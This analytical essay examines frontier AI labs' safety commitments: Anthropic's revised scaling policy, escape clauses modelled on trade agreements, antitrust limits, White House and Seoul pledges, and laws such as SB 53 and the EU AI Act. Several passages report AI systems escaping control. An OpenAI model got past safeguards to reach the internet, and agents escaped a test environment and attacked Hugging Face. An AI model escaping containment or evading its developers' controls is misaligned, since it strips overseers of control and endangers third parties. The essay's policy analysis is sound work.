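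OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework keeps the older structure but attaches more conditions to the escape clause. If another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A lab could meet that last condition while doing little if the other developer were very careless.

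Google DeepMind had taken a position close to Anthropic's new one a year earlier. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, because they would do society little good if only one company adopted them. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Unlike Anthropic later, it didn't specify how it would respond to particular behavior by rivals.

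Neither company's clause stops it from revising its framework. Instead of meeting every condition in its escape clause, OpenAI could publish a new framework without those conditions.

### The argument over version 3

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3, and Williams and Freund summarize his defense of it. Together with Anthropic's own account, the case for the change runs roughly like this:

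1. The danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one careful lab stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the careful lab loses its ability to do safety research.
3. A lab that has promised more than it can afford will be tempted to misjudge the evidence.
4. So a lab should promise alone only what it is willing to do alone, and be open about the rest.

Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real. The effect of a lone pause is much less certain. They argue that it would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have moved others to act. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one lab pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It was therefore predicting harm, and whether that prediction is right depends on how long the pause lasts and how far ahead the lab is.

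How far a lab must stay at the front to do good is also a matter of degree. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says this works best for the leading company but admits that it still works to some extent for others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this admission to argue that a lab that can improve its competitors' practices from second place gets much of the benefit without spurring everyone to race toward superintelligence.

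Anthropic has since slowed down on its own. On November 30, Amodei said that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the slowdown as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These would be quite different restraints, because a company can delay training while still releasing models it has already trained.

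Anthropic paused even after dropping its promise to do so, which somewhat supports Karnofsky's side. OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. But both delays were voluntary. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the company alone decides whether it believes that, so outsiders cannot plan around its decision. He says the company hopes to formalize its recent voluntary steps over time.

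The third premise, about temptation, seems to me the strongest part of the case. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have triggered very costly safeguards or a halt, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. With less at stake, the company declared its research threshold met in November. Legal risk could also explain the declaration, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits. It made the declaration in a securities filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

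Zvi Mowshowitz and other critics hold that the revision broke promises that people had relied on. The complaint holds if Anthropic let people believe it was bound, people acted on that belief, and the company withdrew the promise when keeping it was about to require sacrifices, even if pausing alone would have been unwise.

There is decent evidence for each part. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause commitment was binding and failed to correct it. Amodei says many of the thousands of candidates the company has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He doesn't single out the pause promise, but it was among the best-known parts of the company's safety policy. Anthropic explained that it was restructuring the RSP before it reached the higher levels.

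The policy always had an escape clause, but defenders can't quite use it to justify the change. The clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a specified condition was met, and Anthropic changed the policy without saying that the condition had been met. Defenders can also point out that Anthropic had always called the policy a living document. The text supports this defense better, but it implies that the policy was never much of a constraint, since Anthropic could revise it at will.

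Williams and Freund were rather negative about Anthropic's revision at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, because using the clause would have encouraged the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Losing the promise troubled them less than it did others because they had never thought a pause likely. But they worry that other labs will treat the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and they think Anthropic could have made more promises without conditions, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability.

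The suggestion of a spending floor deserves more attention than it got. A floor has a known cost, doesn't depend on what rivals do, and makes it clear whether the company has complied. Anthropic's argument about collective action is not a reason to refuse it.

### When an exit strengthens a promise

Trade agreements are a better model for escape clauses than any of the labs' policies. Governments that cut tariffs know that a future slump may bring heavy pressure to protect some industry, but they don't know when or how much. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner, in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), model agreements that let a government raise tariffs temporarily when this happens, if it accepts a penalty. Without an escape clause, some governments would never sign, and a government under enough pressure would abandon the agreement altogether instead of breaking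 the rule for a while and then returning to it.

An escape clause works because using it carries a penalty. Without one, governments would use the clause under the slightest pressure, and the agreement would be worthless. If the penalty is too severe, no government uses the clause, and they must again choose between complying and letting the agreement collapse. A suitable penalty also removes the need to check how much pressure a government is under, because accepting the penalty shows that the pressure is serious.

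The lab in the previous section would lose 46 by an outright breach. Keeping its promise would ordinarily lose it 40, but there is a one-in-five chance that it would lose 200 instead. An exit penalty of 43 works well for this lab. In ordinary times it keeps the promise, since it would lose more by leaving. In the bad case it leaves openly and loses 43 rather than breaching and losing 46. With an exit penalty of 30 it would leave even in ordinary times, and with a penalty of 60 it would breach in the bad case. The workable range is narrow because the penalty for a breach is barely larger than the ordinary loss from compliance. Raising the breach penalty would allow a more substantial exit penalty.

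OpenAI's clause comes closest to making an exit burdensome, since the company would have to admit publicly that it was lowering its safeguards and still keep them stronger than its rival's. Anthropic's old clause required the company to put effort into lobbying. Under version 3 of Anthropic's policy, both the board and the trust must approve the company's risk report if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risks anyway. This requirement is also a burden, but only insiders enforce it.

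None of these clauses specifies when the exception ends. Under the World Trade Organization's rules on safeguards, a country may normally protect an industry for up to four years, and for eight at most. A lab could likewise be allowed to suspend a safety measure for six months, after which it would have to restore the measure or use the exit again on the same terms.

An escape clause can strengthen a scaling policy only if amending the policy is at least as hard as using the clause. A lab that can rewrite its promise with a board vote and a changelog entry will do so rather than meet harder conditions for an exception, which is largely what happened to the RSP. A policy can make amendments harder, for example by requiring a long notice period before they take effect or by not applying them to models already in training.

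### Checking what rivals are doing

If a lab's promise depends on what its rivals do, someone has to find out what they are doing. Anthropic promises to match competitors' safeguards "as far as we can tell based on our best efforts", which is honest but gives outsiders little to check. The labs' secrecy makes checking harder. In METR's wider assessment of Anthropic, the company removed information, including some forecasts for future models, that it said could help other AI developers go faster. To verify Anthropic's position, competitors would therefore need information that Anthropic most wants to keep from them.

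The dispute over 1.97 also shows how hard checking would be even with cooperation. METR had private data from a willing company and still couldn't say with confidence which side of the line the company was on. A rival with only press releases and public models would do far worse. The practical solution is probably for an outside party, such as an evaluator working inside each company, to see each lab's data and report only whether the condition holds.

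Conditional promises can also have no effect. If two labs each promise to meet a standard if the other does, both can keep their promises without meeting it. One lab has to go first, ideally with a step small enough that it could accept the loss if nobody follows. Anthropic's 14-day wait could be such a step. The company could lengthen the wait if competitors adopted it, and would have lost two weeks per model if they didn't.

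### Antitrust

Labs could instead agree to delay together, but competition law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab that postpones a model on its own faces little legal risk, but if several labs agree to postpone theirs, a plaintiff could describe the agreement as a deal to restrict output.

Safety is not a dependable defense in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Labs would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement to stop racing by saying that racing makes AI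 dangerous. A shared testing standard that leaves each company free to decide when to release would be easier to defend.

Even a published offer carries some antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, which had used a public call with investors to signal what it would do on prices if its only rival cooperated. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude. The comparison with Appendix A is loose, because the appendix concerns safeguards rather than prices and has an evident public purpose, but "we will delay if you do" is also an offer that depends on what a rival does.

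Labs can lower their antitrust risk by working through the government. The law generally protects companies that jointly lobby for a statute, and a statute that set the pace for everyone would remove the need for an agreement between labs. Amodei has proposed legislation of this kind, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. The Defense Production Act also lets the executive branch sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. But that protection depends on the administration's continued support. A new attorney general could treat the same cooperation as a cartel, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the federal government's position. The banks' climate alliance showed how a shared pledge can become a legal liability when politics change.

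### A shared limit, and how to measure it

Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. Lotz reports that they want evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, along with shared safety standards. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past a limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This is another if-then commitment, but the whole industry would share one threshold instead of each company setting its own.

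The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N pieces, where the model gave the piece that actually came next a probability of p, it is

**perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)**

A model that gave every correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. Labs could run the calculation on the same agreed text and compare results without revealing how they trained their models. Using perplexity would also avoid much of the argument about what counts as "doubling" progress.

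Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push labs toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and developers reward success. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The limit might therefore slow one part of AI development while speeding up another that is harder to measure.

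A published limit can also leave unclear which models it covers. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI said that the systems it deploys should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. According to later accounts, the company released a coding model that exceeded this rate because it expected people to use the model for programming rather than as a general assistant. If those accounts are accurate, xAI released the model by reading its own rule narrowly, without amending it or using an escape clause. The exception may be sensible, but a company that thinks so should write it into its policy before it has a model that needs it.

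The harder problem with Altman and Brockman's proposal is that the limit is "evolving", so somebody has to decide when to raise it. If each lab decides for itself, the limit is no firmer than the RSP's amendment clause. If the labs decide together, they risk an antitrust suit unless the government approves the decision. But a government that can approve a higher limit can also be persuaded to do so overnight, as the order that Trump shelved in May suggests.

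## Pledges made to a government

When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, he left in place the pledges that companies had made to the Biden White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody ever rescinded them. The pledges still stand formally, though the administration that collected them has left office.

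AI companies have made four main sets of promises to governments since 2023, none with a known penalty for breach. The penalty F and the collateral H are therefore both zero in the condition C ≤ R + qF + H, so a lab's reputation (R) alone has to outweigh the cost of keeping its word (C).

| Pledge | Duties | Deadline | Who checks | Who could release the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Eight, including red-teaming, protecting model weights and public reporting | None | Nobody | The companies themselves; the pledges also end once regulation covers substantially the same issues |
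| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds; hold back a model that can't stay below them | February 2025, for the framework | Nobody | The companies themselves, but no single government |
| Testing agreements, August 2024 and May 2026 | Give federal testers early access to new models | Before public release | The testing body, now CAISI | In practice either side, by ceasing to cooperate |
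| White House accord, September 2026 | Four layers of controls and audits | None in the text; officials and companies set the first dates in December | An auditor that each company hires, and a committee of its board | The companies themselves; a later president could also ignore it |

### The 2023 commitments

Besides the duties in the table, the companies promised to share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people identify AI-generated content, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

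The pledges are less clear about which models they cover. The July text applied to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. If "current" means July 2023, the pledge now covers almost every new model from a large developer. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, the pledge covers only a model more powerful than everyone else's, so it does not bind a company in second place. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

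Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on whether they had kept their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores in all. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised.

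The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%.

The companies did worst on securing model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only 17% fits their other findings, because none of the five companies that scored above zero met all three indicators, so the average across all sixteen can't exceed 21%.

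These scores measure public disclosure, and only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to disclose anything. A company that keeps its excellent security secret scores zero, though it may have good reasons for secrecy. Companies can also earn points without doing much. Fourteen got full marks for identifying AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either. The scores also can't show what the pledge changed, since a company might have tested its models anyway.

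Wang and colleagues collected evidence up to December 31, 2024, three weeks before Biden left office, so the 53% describes how companies behaved while the administration that had asked for the pledges was still in office. Scoring the same companies again on the same indicators would show how much their compliance fell afterwards.

Experts who spoke to FedScoop during the transition disagreed. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected compliance to lose priority as federal pressure fell. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of these areas. Both could be right, because companies would probably keep doing what their customers or engineers wanted anyway, and the loss of pressure would affect the promises that were expensive or hard to observe.

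### A deadline that outlasted its hosts

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would keep its models' risks below them. If a company couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

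The signatories included Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China, and the British and South Korean governments co-hosted the Seoul summit. By the time the Paris summit opened in February 2025, British voters had removed Rishi Sunak's government, South Korea's parliament had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol, and Trump had replaced Biden. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks that month anyway, and xAI published a draft. But compliance was incomplete. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, fewer than the number of companies that had signed in Seoul.

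The companies that met the deadline had promised to publish a framework, which took little effort and was easy to check, and their rivals were due to produce theirs at a public event. Once a framework is online, it can also stay there even if the government loses interest.

The promise to hold back a dangerous model has held up less well. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, but in February 2026 it dropped its general promise to pause, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text. The company could reply that each signatory sets its own thresholds and that it has only changed its own. The commitments don't appoint anyone to judge such a reply, so the question will probably stay open.

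### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, giving it direct access to their models to assess the risks. The institute, now CAISI, kept testing under Trump, and both companies described their continuing work with it in September 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI evaluate new models before release. The reviews cover cybersecurity, misuse and broader national security concerns, but officials aren't blocking releases.

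These agreements have survived a change of president better than the 2023 commitments, probably because the government benefits from them. The next administration cared little for Biden's safety agenda but still wanted to know whether a new model could break into computer networks.

Google and Microsoft promised in July 2023 to share information with governments. As of the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with doing so, because of their memoranda. Google and Microsoft made their testing agreements almost three years after the pledge, under a different president who had his own reasons for seeking them.

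But the government's interest also limits what the agreements protect. CAISI could stop testing for a risk that no longer interests officials, and a company could release a model without fixing what the testers found. A lab that wants outsiders to check its models for misaligned goals can't count on an agency focused mainly on hacking.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 grew out of a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support, according to press accounts collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

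Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
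2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of these practices. She adds that such controls don't always work, citing an OpenAI model that had recently got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

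None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may learn no more than it did under the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges include a way for the public to verify them, such as a report after six months on what each company had done.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists seven signatures: Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI. Some lists name SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of it. The White House named the same six companies in its December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Accounts of who signed can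 be confusing because Trump spoke of a large group of leaders, and because Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch although neither company signed. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but therefore no duties under the accord.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump compared the accord to "a constitution". Neither that comparison nor his phrase "morally binding" gives anyone a right to sue, but both may make a breach more embarrassing. While Trump is in office, he can also do a company more serious harm, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. But that threat isn't tied to safety, since a company could neglect its audits and stay in favor, or complete every audit and fall out with the White House over something else.

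The deadlines that the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force on December 3 are loose. Each company is to hire an auditor by the end of the year, form its internal team, and announce a plan for the technical controls. But the companies say only that they "will aim to" hold the January board reviews. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who never completes an audit.

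### The case for pledges, and the case against

The best argument for these pledges is that they can be made quickly. The accord took about a week from dinner to signature, while Congress had passed no general law on AI safety in the three years before it. A joint pledge also gives rivals a shared baseline. A lab that hires an auditor on its own bears a cost that its competitors avoid, but under the accord five of them have promised to hire one too.

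A pledge can also become the basis for a legal requirement. When the White House announced the 2023 commitments, it was already preparing an executive order and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. The order, issued three months later, required developers to report on two of their pledges, red-teaming and protecting model weights. The 2026 signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees.

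Critics answer that a pledge can take the place of a law. On the day of the accord, Trump promised that the government wouldn't limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". Amodei called the accord "a start", but Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as treating the job as done. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that if voluntary commitments become permanent, there will be a decade of them with "no enforceable accountability". The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) also argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

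The record so far supports the critics at the federal level. The 2023 pledges led to an order that Trump revoked, and the bipartisan legislation never passed. California did write the idea of a published safety framework into law, although the Seoul commitments were not made to its legislature. A pledge to a president therefore seems to produce lasting law only if some legislature takes it up.

Without a law requiring a company to keep its pledge, outsiders have no remedy if the company breaks it, except any claims they may have under general laws against misleading customers or investors. The government that received the pledge can complain, but only if it still cares about it. Turner Lee predicted in 2024 that the next administration would not care.

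A company that means to keep its pledge can use the period of government attention to set up arrangements that will continue after that attention ends. The auditors due by December 31 are an opportunity to do this. If a company hires an auditor for one year and can cancel at will, the audits may last only as long as the White House's interest. A contract for several years would be harder to drop, particularly if the auditor had the right to publish its findings and, if dismissed, to say why.

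## Laws that hold a lab to its published policy

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a fine. The White House pledges created no such legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom pointed to the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

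A voluntary policy can also have legal force without an AI statute, because ordinary laws against deception cover what a lab tells customers or investors about the safeguards it uses. Under either kind of law, the lab writes the commitments it is held to and can usually change them.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which was also the main threshold in Biden's cancelled reporting order. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

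A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies when a model may be dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law doesn't set any thresholds or prescribe any safeguards.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, so a lab's framework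 need not address the Pentagon's lawful use of a model.

If the company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It doesn't have to get anyone's approval or give advance notice. Anthropic's own same-day rule is stricter.

With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

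Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers catastrophic harm that has occurred, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A lab might therefore have no duty under this law to report a model that broke into another company's servers but injured nobody.

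Employees may learn of a broken promise before the state does. SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against staff who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

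Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but the law gives customers and neighbors no right to sue.

The maximum of $1 million per violation severely limits F in the condition C ≤ R + qF + H. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Unless a court counts many violations, the fine alone won't change a decision about a major release. The law probably has more effect through R, because a court's finding that a lab broke its own rules would be far more embarrassing than a critic's accusation.

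### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

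The bill that New York's legislature first passed banned a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of the developer's own policy. The amendments removed that ban.

European law sets safety duties by statute and treats a lab's own document as a way to show that it meets them. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers people in Europe one of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks", secure the model and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses has the same duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

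A signatory to the code writes a safety framework, gives it to the European Commission's AI Office, and says in advance what level of risk it will accept. It promises to go ahead with a model only if the risks meet that standard. The company has considerable freedom in setting the standard, but the code requires every signatory to consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

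Under the Act, the Commission can enforce these duties from August 2, 2026. Officials can demand documents, evaluate a model themselves, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. They can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue every quarter, 3% of its annual turnover would be about $2 billion. The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for a first offense, but even one-twentieth of that amount, about $100 million, would be 100 times California's maximum for one violation.

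### Claims that need no AI statute

Website privacy policies gained legal force in the late 1990s, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began to bring cases against companies that broke the policies they had voluntarily published. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices. To prove deception, the commission has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers on a point that matters to them. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

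One of these cases involved Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course and had promised not to share customers' data. According to the FTC's 2004 complaint, the company then revised its policy and rented out data it had collected under the old one. It settled. Under the commission's theory, a company may change its promise to future customers but may not apply the change to people who dealt with it under the old terms.

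A lab that sold two-year contracts while advertising certain safeguards might similarly owe those customers the safeguards until the contracts end. The analogy is imperfect because a privacy policy protects the customer's own data, whereas safeguards against bioterrorism mostly protect strangers, so a court could doubt that they influenced anyone's purchase.

The FTC is also poorly suited to enforce a promise that has to survive a policy shift. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, after a review that the administration's AI plan had called for.

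State attorneys general have similar powers and don't answer to the president. In 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued two advisories on how existing state law applies to AI. Bonta is a Democrat, but Republicans have been at least as active. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's deceptive-practices act on June 1, 2026. The suit's ten counts also include negligence and public nuisance, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general later joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI about a security breach, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

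Investors can sue too. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares to the public is liable for a materially false or misleading statement in its registration statement, even if the mistake was honest. Damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offering price. If a company raised $10 billion and its shares fell 10% below that price, investors could claim up to $1 billion, less any part of the fall that the company could show had other causes. For statements made elsewhere, investors usually have to prove that the company intended to mislead them or was reckless.

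In shareholder suits, courts distinguish between facts and aspirations. When Hewlett-Packard's chief executive left over breaches of its ethics code, shareholders sued because the company had promoted the code. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim in 2017, partly because such a code expresses aspirations that can't be objectively false. Massey Energy, a coal company, had given investors figures on its accident rate and praised its own safety record before an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. A court let the shareholders' case proceed, and it settled for $265 million. A lab's statement that "we take safety seriously" resembles Hewlett-Packard's code, while a report that it tests every model for a given danger is closer to Massey's accident figures.

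Anthropic's offering documents contain many warnings about safety, including that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also warns that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic states that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

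These warnings make safety commitments somewhat easier to keep, because a shareholder who complains that a safeguard lost the company a government contract will have been told of that risk before buying shares. But the warnings don't oblige Anthropic to keep any safeguard. Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing the company to letting evaluators work inside it, but making the rest of its plan for slowing AI development depend on the whole industry. Anthropic did delay a training run on its own a month later, but on that reading an investor couldn't have demanded the delay.

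Private shareholders can sue under securities law even when federal officials have lost interest in enforcing it, but their access to the courts depends partly on those officials. In September 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission said it would no longer delay a share offering because the company required shareholders to take their claims to private arbitration. If a lab adopted such a requirement and the courts upheld it, a judge might never review much of its conduct.

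### California's case against OpenAI

When California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, it relied on older laws. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

The suit concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this days later, from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Bonta's office also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that the company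 admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes a two-part case against OpenAI, for making deceptive safety claims and for developing models that could endanger the public. Only the deception claim depends on what OpenAI said, so if the nuisance claim succeeds, a court could restrict dangerous testing however carefully the company had worded its policies.

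Bonta had good reasons to use the older laws. Under SB 53, a lab that breaks its framework faces only a fine, but he wants a court to order OpenAI to change its conduct. The attack may also have fallen outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, because a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Although the Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh.

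A violation of SB 53 could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. That law bans "unlawful" business acts, and courts let plaintiffs rely on violations of other statutes to prove one.

In February 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project tried to invoke SB 53 against OpenAI, alleging that the company had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, because the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Under SB 53, the group couldn't sue over this dispute about wording and could only ask the attorney general to act. Vague drafting therefore protects a lab, because it makes a breach harder to prove and gives a busy prosecutor a reason to choose another case.

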